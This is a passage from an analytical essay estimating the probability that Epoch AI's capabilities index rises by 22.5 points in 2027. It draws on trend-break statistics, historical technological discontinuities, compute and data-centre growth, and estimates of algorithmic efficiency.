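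This uncertainty raises the probability of an extreme year. The average of the three gains is 16 points. A bell curve with that average and a standard deviation of exactly 3.3 gives a 2.5% chance of at least 22.5 points. Student's t-distribution, a wider curve that statisticians use when they estimate the spread from a few values, gives 12% from the same data. The probability is higher because this curve allows for the possibility that the three gains happened to be unusually close together.

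Some of the spread comes from measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026. If the two errors were independent, the gain between these models would be uncertain by nearly 4 points in either direction. The real figure should be smaller, because both models were scored on many of the same tests and their errors are probably correlated. Even so, a forecaster predicting whether the published index will rise by 22.5 points has to allow for measurement error as well as changes in AI capability.

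### From a trend to a probability

This illustration assumes that the gain follows a bell curve with an expected value of 15 points and a standard deviation of 4 points. The threshold of 22.5 is 7.5 points above the expected gain, or 7.5 / 4 = 1.875 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is about 3%. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the threshold is only 1.25 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 11%.

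Uncertainty about the trend matters roughly as much. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate of progress since April 2024 runs from 13 to 18 points a year. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the probability of gaining at least 22.5 points in a year is 1% if the expected gain is 13 points and 13% if it is 18.

Epoch AI's September 2026 projection can be used to check the lower figures. It fits a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, with a slope of 14 points a year, and includes a band that should contain the next record 90% of the time. The band allows for errors in the scores, uncertainty about the line and the scatter of models around it. For 31 December 2026, it runs from 166.2 to 176.3. A 22.5-point year would require a score of 177.6, which is above the band, implying a chance of less than 5%. This supports an estimate like 3% if the trend continues unchanged. However,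 the band extends only four months past the data, and a forecast for all of 2027 needs a wider one.

A bell curve may also be the wrong shape, since a year's gain is the sum of a few steps of very unequal size. The September list contains 17 new records after GPT-4. The median step was 2.0 points, but o1-mini added 6.6 and o1 added 6.0. Together they made up more than three quarters of 2024's gain. When one or two models can contribute that much, very high totals are more likely than a bell curve implies.

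### Adding the chance of a trend break

All of these figures depend on the underlying rate staying near 15 points a year. The rate changed in 2024, and a forecast for 2027 should allow for another change.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the rate doubles halfway through the year. The first half would then bring 7.5 points and the second half 15, for an expected total of exactly 22.5, so the chance of reaching the threshold would be 50%. (The answer is the same if the break is equally likely on any day of the year, because early and late breaks balance out.) With a standard deviation of 4, the combined probability is:

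0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 50% = 2.3% + 12.5% ≈ 15%

More than four fifths of the total comes from the possible break. The table shows how the result changes with the two assumptions:

| Chance of a doubling during the year | Standard deviation of 4 | Standard deviation of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 8% | 15% |
| 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 40% | 22% | 26% |

If a forecaster assumes there will be no break, choosing a standard deviation of 6 instead of 4 more than triples the probability. If they assume a 25% chance of a break, the same choice raises it by only a third. Thinking carefully about breaks is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of ordinary variation.

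The 25% could come from the refitted index, which contains one break in the four years to December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that METR's time horizons, which go back to 2019, also contain one break, in October 2024, for a rate of about one year in six. But one event is weak evidence of a frequency. Analysts also had a reason to examine these years, since progress already seemed to have sped up, and that makes breaks look more common than they are.

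The size of the break is another assumption. Epoch AI found an acceleration of 40% in METR's data, not 100%. A 40% increase halfway through the year gives an expected gain of 18 points and a 13% chance of reaching 22.5. With the same 25% chance of a break and a standard deviation of 4, the combined probability falls from 15% to about 6%.

### How to find a trend break

A break has to show up in the scores before anyone can count it. Epoch AI's method starts by keeping only the models that set a record, which left 17 points in the refitted data. It then fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

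score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*)

Here *t* is time and *k* is the date of the break. The last term is zero before *k*, so the slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it. A computer tries 5,000 dates for *k*, fits the best lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. It ignores dates near either end of the data, where one of the lines would be fitted to too few points. The ratio (*b* + *c*) / *b* gives the size of the acceleration.

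The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 index points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. Ho and colleagues had fitted the same kind of line on their own scale and found slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year, or about 8.4 and 16.5 index points. Their ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so the best-known acceleration in the data would not have counted as a detection under their rule.

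A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the bent line had both the lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and the lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable if the trend bent as if it didn't. That would raise a 20% prior probability of a break to 59%.

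To see how much the fit depended on individual models, Epoch AI repeated it on random samples of its data, with some models missing and others counted more than once. In the middle 90% of results, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the break from March 2023 to August 2024. The date may be even less certain than this range suggests. In the edition used for the fit, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 and was dated May 2024. In the September 2026 edition, the May version scores only 127.2, and a September 2024 version scores 132.7. This moves some of the frontier's rise from May to September, so a new fit would probably place the break later than April.

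Ho and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster would have done by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, days before the first reasoning models. The forecast was too low for the following year, though they call the shortfall slight, and they had deliberately picked the least favourable date. Still, the frontier rose 20 points over those twelve months, from 130 to 150, more than twice the 8 points a year that had been normal before April 2024. A forecaster who assumed that the earlier rate was fixed would not have predicted the fastest twelve months up to that point.

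A bend is only one way for progress to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. This penalises a curve that only fits the noise in past data.

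On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), curves with an acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The most successful curve gave reasoning models their own line, with a jump from the line for other models and a slope two to three times as steep. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, the coding benchmark WeirdML, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily, so the 2024 break may be smaller in other kinds of work.

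Several smoothly rising curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines. If the rate jumps occasionally and then stays constant, 15 points is a sensible expectation for a year without a break. If the rate rises continuously, the expected gain for 2027 is already above 15, and a gain of 22.5 points is more likely even without a break. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies and that detecting them requires other methods.

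### False alarms

A break during the forecast year matters most if someone can spot it early. Ho and colleagues tested whether this is possible using artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In their worked example, they simulated 600 models spread over ten years, whose capability rose at a steady rate until the start of 2027 and faster afterwards, with some random scatter. They also simulated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and tested each model on a random quarter of them. They then used their method to estimate capabilities from the test scores alone and look for a bend in the frontier.

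With moderate scatter, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models had sped up. Scatter affected detection time most, and raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

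Such quick detection leaves little room for error. At the normal rate of 15 points a year, scores rise 3.75 points in three months. At double that rate, they rise 7.5. The difference is only slightly larger than the error Epoch AI allows for in a single recent score. One model that scores high by chance can therefore look like the start of a break, and a search across thousands of dates has many chances to find a false break. The method's false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the scatter and the length of the observation period.

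If a forecaster thinks a real doubling is 20% likely, they should expect 20 real doublings in 100 such occasions. If the method catches 90% of them (an assumed figure), it raises 18 correct alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, it also raises about 30 false alarms on the other 80 occasions. So 18 of the 48 alarms are correct, and an alarm raises the probability of a doubling from 20% to about 37%. The probability would rise to 62% with the best false-alarm rate, 14%, and to 29% with the worst, 54%.

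An alarm multiplies the odds that the acceleration is real by its likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.38, or about 2.4. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observation is if the acceleration is real as it is if it isn't. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.62, or about one sixth, and lowers the probability from 20% to 4%. Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm, though this depends heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate. If the method caught only half of real doublings, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability only to 17%.

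An alarm also changes the yearly forecast only modestly. In the illustration with a standard deviation of 4, a 20% chance of a doubling halfway through the year gives a 12% chance of a 22.5-point gain. Raising the chance of a doubling to 37% raises the chance of that gain to about 20%. The alarm would also arrive late, because a break on 1 July wouldn't show until September or October, when most of the year is over.

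Fable 5.2 illustrates the difficulty. Its score of 174 on 9 November is almost exactly at the top of the band that Epoch AI drew in September for that date. If the trend hadn't changed, a record model would score that high only about one time in twenty. If the rate had doubled at the start of July, the trend line would have reached about 173 by then, so the score would be ordinary. But one unusually good model on an unchanged trend would produce the same score. The scores of the next few record-holders should distinguish between the two explanations.

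### Jumps in older technologies

A few years of AI scores are thin evidence, so it makes sense to look at other technologies. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched history for discontinuities, which are sudden leaps far above an existing trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) aimed to judge whether AI is likely to undergo one. The project measured each leap by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate.

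In one example, AI Impacts tracked how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic and found six leaps of at least about ten years ahead of the trend. The steamship *Oregon*, at 18.6 knots in 1884, was ten years ahead. The first non-stop flight, made by a bomber at 106 knots in 1919, was 351 years ahead, and an intercontinental missile, at about 10,000 knots in 1957, was about 500 years ahead. In the record for sending messages across the ocean, the second telegraph cable of 1866 was a leap of 1,335 years.

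By April 2020, AI Impacts had covered 37 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. AI Impacts lists another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

The annual probability of a leap depends on how many years the 37 trends cover, as well as on the count of ten events. If the average trend covered a century (an assumption, to show the scale), the total would be 3,700 years. Leaps of more than a century's progress would then have occurred in about 0.3% of those years, and leaps of any size in 1.7%. These rates are probably too high for a typical technology. Grace mentions bounties for people who sent in discontinuities, so the collection favours trends in which somebody had already noticed a leap. On the other hand, leaps may cluster in periods of rapid invention. Five of the six leaps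 in Atlantic crossing speed fall between 1884 and 1957, a rate of about 7% a year, and AI today resembles such a period more than it does the centuries of sailing ships.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that the base rate of large leaps appears low. It treats the first appearance of a technology separately, since every measure that starts at zero must become nonzero at some point.

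The comparison doesn't transfer easily to a one-year forecast, mainly because a history of leaps of ten years or more can't show how often progress runs six months ahead. A 22.5-point year is 7.5 points above the trend of 15 points a year, or six months of extra progress. The smallest of the six Atlantic leaps represents ten years, which would be 150 ECI points at that rate. The largest single step in Epoch AI's September list, o1-mini's 6.6 points, was worth less than ten months at the pace before April 2024.

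The ECI also combines dozens of benchmarks, whereas ship speed and bridge span are single quantities. A model that suddenly masters one kind of test raises its overall score only a little, so leaps should be rarer on the index than on its components. They can still happen, because a general improvement in training can raise most of a model's results at once. This is probably what happened with o1-mini and o1.

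AI Impacts also counted leaps, while most of the starting probability comes from the chance of a lasting change in the rate of progress. A technology can double its pace without a leap, as the AI frontier roughly did after April 2024. The historical cases are therefore mainly evidence about the small chance that one model is years ahead of its predecessors. If leaps equal to a century of past progress have a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, they would add less than half a percentage point to a starting probability of 15%.

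## Compute investment as an indicator

Compute growth is a reason to change the starting probability of around 15% only if it is faster or slower than usual. A forecaster then needs to know whether the change in growth would come soon enough to affect the year's models, and how many percentage points to add or subtract.

### From spending to a released model

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, pay for much of the hardware behind AI. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Some of that money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to maintaining existing systems, so not all of it can add new compute in 2026.

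The rest buys chips, which need a finished data centre before an AI company can use them. The company then runs experiments to find out which methods work, carries out a final training run with the best of them, and releases the model. Construction is the slowest stage. The construction times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho wrote in 2025. For installation, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run. Counting back from a release at the end of December 2027 gives rough deadlines:

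| Stage | Usual time | Latest start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | 2022 or 2023 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years | Spring 2025 |
| Building a very large data centre or its power plant | 2–3 years | Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 |
| Building an ordinary large data centre | 1–2 years | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| Installing chips after their sale | 3–6 months | March to June 2027 |
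| Final training run | 3 months | End of September 2027 |

Someone forecasting 2027 in December 2026 can treat the chip factories and nearly all the data centres as fixed, though xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Companies can still buy chips in early 2027, but only what existing factories can make. They can wait longest to decide how to divide their compute between training, experiments and serving users.

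The deadlines move earlier if training runs get longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. A nine-month run would have to start by the end of March 2027 to produce a model that year.

### The largest sites

A very large training run is easiest to do in one place, so the size of the biggest data centres is a useful early sign. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Between August 2024 and mid-2026, the record for a single site grew 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI dated Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, to July 2026 and expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027.

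The next record on its list is Goodnight, a site for Google DeepMind, with 2.0 million H100 equivalents on 1 October 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids follows in November with 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 with 3.7 million. Over the fifteen months from Colossus 2 to Goodnight, the record would grow 1.8-fold, compared with 4.4-fold on the earlier trend. A three-month training run started the day Goodnight opens would finish around New Year, so these sites are much more likely to affect scores in 2028 than in 2027.

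Companies can still get bigger sites while the size of the largest site stays flat. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's site in Abilene and a first phase of QTS Cedar Rapids to reach about a million H100 equivalents each in October or November 2026, and Abilene would double in size. A company can also link several campuses for one training run, though this is uncommon and nobody has demonstrated it at frontier scale. Epoch AI allows three months' error either way on the opening dates of the record sites, and it considers delays more likely than early openings. The list of record sites is mainly evidence against a single training run in 2027 that is far larger than any before.

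### The accounting equation

To judge what a larger run would bring, Ho and colleagues relate capability to compute with a short equation:

C = *k* · ln(F) + *b*

*C* is a model's capability in the paper's own units, each worth about 24 ECI points. *F* is its training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. The term *b* is algorithmic quality, so a model with a higher *b* needs less compute to reach the same capability. The constant *k* is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

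Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the four models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average *k* is 0.168. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That growth adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 units a year. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Together, these add up to 0.57, close to the observed trend of 0.55.

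This looks like a successful test of the equation, but the result is partly built in. Nobody measures *b* directly. Ho and colleagues calculate it for each model as C − *k* · ln(F), so it absorbs whatever capability compute doesn't explain. If *k* is too low, compute gets too little credit and *b* gets the rest, and the total stays about the same. Their separate results for the three families demonstrate this:

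| Family | *k* | Yearly gain from fivefold compute | Yearly gain in *b* | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Compute accounts for more than half of progress in the second row and a third in the last, yet the totals are almost identical, so the close match with 0.55 isn't evidence that *k* is right. At most, the match is a check on the growth rate of compute. With *k* at 0.168, the observed trend implies that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fivefold.

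### What an unusual year needs

The equation is still useful for working out how much compute an above-trend year would take. A year at *m* times the trend needs (*m* − 1) × 0.55 units more than usual. Dividing by *k* gives the extra growth in the logarithm of effective compute, so

extra effective compute = e^((*m* − 1) × 0.55 / *k*)

A year at 1.5 times the trend (*m* = 1.5) gives an exponent of 0.275 / 0.168 = 1.64, which corresponds to about 5 times as much effective compute as a normal year would bring. The highest estimate of *k* lowers this to 4 times, and the lowest raises it to 10 times. A year at twice the trend corresponds to about 26 times as much (range 16 to 98), which equals the growth of a second normal year.

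Better algorithms can supply part of the extra effective compute. If algorithms improve only at their usual rate, training compute has to grow about 25-fold in the year for *m* = 1.5, which is five times the usual fivefold growth. The 22.5-point threshold used so far is 1.5 times the faster trend since April 2024, so it is a little harder to reach and requires 6.5 times the usual effective compute.

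Converted to the ECI, *k* is worth 4.0 points for each factor of *e*, so a doubling of training compute adds 2.8 points. This makes it possible to translate a view about compute into a probability. The calculation below starts from the earlier illustration, with an expected gain of 15 points, a standard deviation of 4 and no trend break:

| Growth in training compute over the year | Expected gain | Chance of at least 22.5 points |
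| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6 | Under 0.1% |
| 2.5-fold | 12.2 | 0.5% |
| 5-fold (usual) | 15.0 | 3% |
| 10-fold | 17.8 | 12% |
| 25-fold | 21.4 | 39% |

Growth has to double for the chance to reach 12%. The probabilities would vary less in practice, because nobody knows *k* precisely and a new model may not use all the compute available to its developer.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI has published growth rates for several stages between spending and training:

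| What is growing | Growth in a year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7-fold | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| World stock of AI compute | 3-fold | 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute | 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Training compute of the largest models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |

Compute grows faster than spending because chips improve, with Epoch AI estimating about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's total. In late 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Some of this money went on higher prices, since the hourly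 cost of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May.

These rates are all high, but they are the same rates that produced the 15-point trend. None suggests 25-fold growth in training compute, or even tenfold. New chip capacity is growing more slowly than in 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

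Chip sales surged in 2023, shortly before the trend break of 2024. This is weak evidence that chip sales predict faster progress, because it is only one case and the first reasoning models, which probably account for much of the break, depended more on a new training method than on enormous training runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep growing faster than the rest of the industry through 2027. Together they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI example, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that they can't outgrow the industry, and continuing to quadruple their compute every year would require capital spending to more than double each year from around $1 trillion.

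### Experiments, training runs and users

The amount of compute a company owns or rents is a poor guide to the size of its next training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The Chinese figures have wide error bars because they combine stock market filings with estimates of each model's training cost.

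A company that devotes a tenth of its research compute to final runs could make its next run five times larger without buying more chips, but it would have to give up almost half of its other research. Raising the share from 10% to 20% looks more attractive because it doubles the run, which is worth 2.8 ECI points by the accounting equation, and takes only a ninth of the compute from everything else. Reallocation is thus the quickest way for compute to produce a surprise within a year, and outsiders can't see it in spending figures.

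Serving users takes up chips that AI companies could otherwise use for research. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its research compute that year at about $9 billion, which leaves roughly $7 billion for running its products. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. If a company's total compute quadruples but the share for research falls from a half to a third, research compute grows only 2.7-fold. Rapid revenue growth can therefore slow the growth of training compute in the short run, even though it pays for more chips later.

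GPT-5 is the clearest case of investment and training compute moving in opposite directions. OpenAI had trained each earlier generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern, twice the total for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

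The reason is post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Companies had typically spent about 100 times as much on compute for pretraining as for post-training, which Epoch AI illustrates with $200 million and $2 million. The new methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training spending at least as useful as tripling pretraining spending. They also let a model with $20 million of pretraining match one with $200 million. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time than it could spare while competitors were catching up.

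A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have expected a record from GPT-4.5 and little improvement from GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, but it scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, below o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released earlier. GPT-5 scored 2.65. The difference is about 13 ECI points, close to a normal year's progress, and compute in the final training run explains none of it.

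In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, is 0.91 units more capable than GPT-4. Tripling compute adds 0.18 units, so compute accounts for at most a fifth of that gain. The fivefold yearly growth in compute used in the accounting equation applies to the models trained with the most compute, which often weren't the most capable.

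Compute may be a better indicator for 2027 than it was for 2025. Post-training compute was growing so fast that in September 2025 Epoch AI expected it to become a large part of the training budget within about a year. After that, tripling it would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run, and better models would again need much more training compute. Epoch AI noted that shortages of good training data and practice tasks could slow the growth of post-training compute.

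### Signs of a shortage

Shortages could push compute growth below its usual pace. AI chips can't work without memory, for example. If memory chips became scarce and expensive, capital spending might keep rising while the computing power added by new chips stalled. Chip shipments are therefore a better indicator than spending.

A shortage of electricity would delay data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power supply will have grown 2.5-fold a year, somewhat slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. Outside forecasts put OpenAI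 at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If it falls well short of that, a forecaster should expect less compute in 2027 as well.

Financing looks like a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project in November 2025. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google-designed chips. The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. One group of lenders with this promise charges 5.75% interest, while lenders without it, who are also last in line for repayment, charge 8.5%.

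The lenders pay out the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027. Much of the money for 2027 is therefore already under contract. A loss of confidence among lenders would mostly affect projects that haven't started, and therefore the models of 2028 and later. A missed stage or a supplier's refusal to guarantee new loans would be more worrying for 2027 than a fall in technology shares.

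Training time will also stop contributing to compute growth at some point. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, a limit that frontier models may reach around 2027. Losing the usual 1.4-fold increase would slow progress by only 1.3 ECI points a year according to the accounting equation, and companies could make up for it by using more chips at once.

### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

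Edelman and Ho expect compute growth to slow even without a sudden shortage. Investors don't know how much a far larger model would earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps and check the returns after each one. But larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer before each decision. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to this wait, though they say the true effect could be half as large.

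They start from OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expect longer waits to delay it to around 2035. The five-year delay is hard to reproduce from their rule, which suggests a delay nearer two years because a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion. Their argument concerns total compute, and they thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share. That would extend the fast growth to 2026 or 2027.

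Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, translate slower compute growth into slower progress. In their model, compute raises METR's time horizon in two ways: it makes training runs larger, and it pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. Since both compute and time horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the model implies a simple rule:

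future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

These are logarithmic growth rates, so if compute growth halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

The rule also lowers the compute growth needed for a fast year. If a company's research compute normally grows fourfold, progress at 1.5 times the trend requires 4^1.5 = 8-fold growth. That is twice the usual amount, rather than the five times required by the accounting equation, because the added compute also speeds up the search for better algorithms. However, the model ignores the time this search takes, which a one-year forecast must account for. Even eightfold growth is well above any current rate in Epoch AI's data.

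Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In the resulting forecast, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later than the trend suggests at 80% success. Delays are longer for more distant goals because more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough research to speed up progress without more compute. If that happened, the predicted delays would be too long. The delays could also be too short, because extra compute may extend the time horizon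 less at higher levels. Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and time horizon on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

Combining the two forecasts gives a rough estimate of the effect on a single year. At 2.2-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase in compute takes 2.9 years. If it takes a year longer, the growth rate falls by about a quarter. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, progress falls by the same proportion, from 15 ECI points to about 11. With a standard deviation of 4 and no trend break, the chance of a 22.5-point year then falls from 3% to about 0.2%.

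There was little sign of this slowdown by late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, so its spending had sped up since Edelman and Ho wrote. OpenAI's projections also show compute growing at close to the old rate until about 2028. Both forecasts are therefore a stronger reason to lower the probability of an above-trend year in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027.

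## Algorithmic efficiency and new training methods

Better algorithms could produce a fast year even if compute grows only at its usual rate. By the accounting equation, the year's gain in algorithmic efficiency would then have to be about 6.5 times the usual factor to produce a 22.5-point year. Researchers' estimates of the usual gain range from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. For a one-year forecast, this disagreement matters less than the chance of a new training method, which could bring months of extra progress at once.

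### How to estimate the rate

Researchers estimate efficiency growth by holding capability fixed and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. If one model reaches a certain score with 10^25 FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10^24, efficiency has risen tenfold. In practice, companies rarely publish their training compute or build a new model that exactly matches an old one's performance.

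Ho and colleagues therefore use the accounting equation, dividing the yearly rise in algorithmic quality by *k*. This gives 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, so a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. The result depends heavily on which of the three Llama families *k* comes from. Efficiency grows 5-fold a year using LLaMA, 4-fold using LLaMA 2, and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error, the range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

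Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three: a halving of the required training compute every eight months, a guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain inferred from prices. The three are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the last figure also concerned the cost of training models rather than running them. That figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which found that the price of a given benchmark result falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips and competition explain part of the fall, and better algorithms account for about threefold.

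Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools one estimate based on running costs with three based on training and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for training efficiency, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This guess includes post-training, for which companies publish too little data to work out a trend.

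### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability level falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher found the smallest training run to have reached it by each date and fitted a line to the decline from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

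The lines are based on few models, and one line fell 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Ho and colleagues' paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determined the result. Scher removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim, though he still considered the method unreliable. Scher predicted that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would take about a twentieth of its compute a year later. Shah's prediction was close, at about a thirteenth.

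Catching up can be much faster than moving the frontier because followers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is of little help to a company already in the lead.

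Algorithmic progress also looks faster than it was when the first model to reach a score used more compute than necessary. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve by that much in a week.

A forecast about the record score depends on frontier progress, which is the amount by which better algorithms would raise the best score at a given amount of compute. A small model that matches last year's leader does not raise the record. A 60-fold catch-up therefore does not imply 60-fold progress at the frontier, although rapid catch-up may show that developers have found methods that would also improve their largest models.

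### Uncertainty about the average

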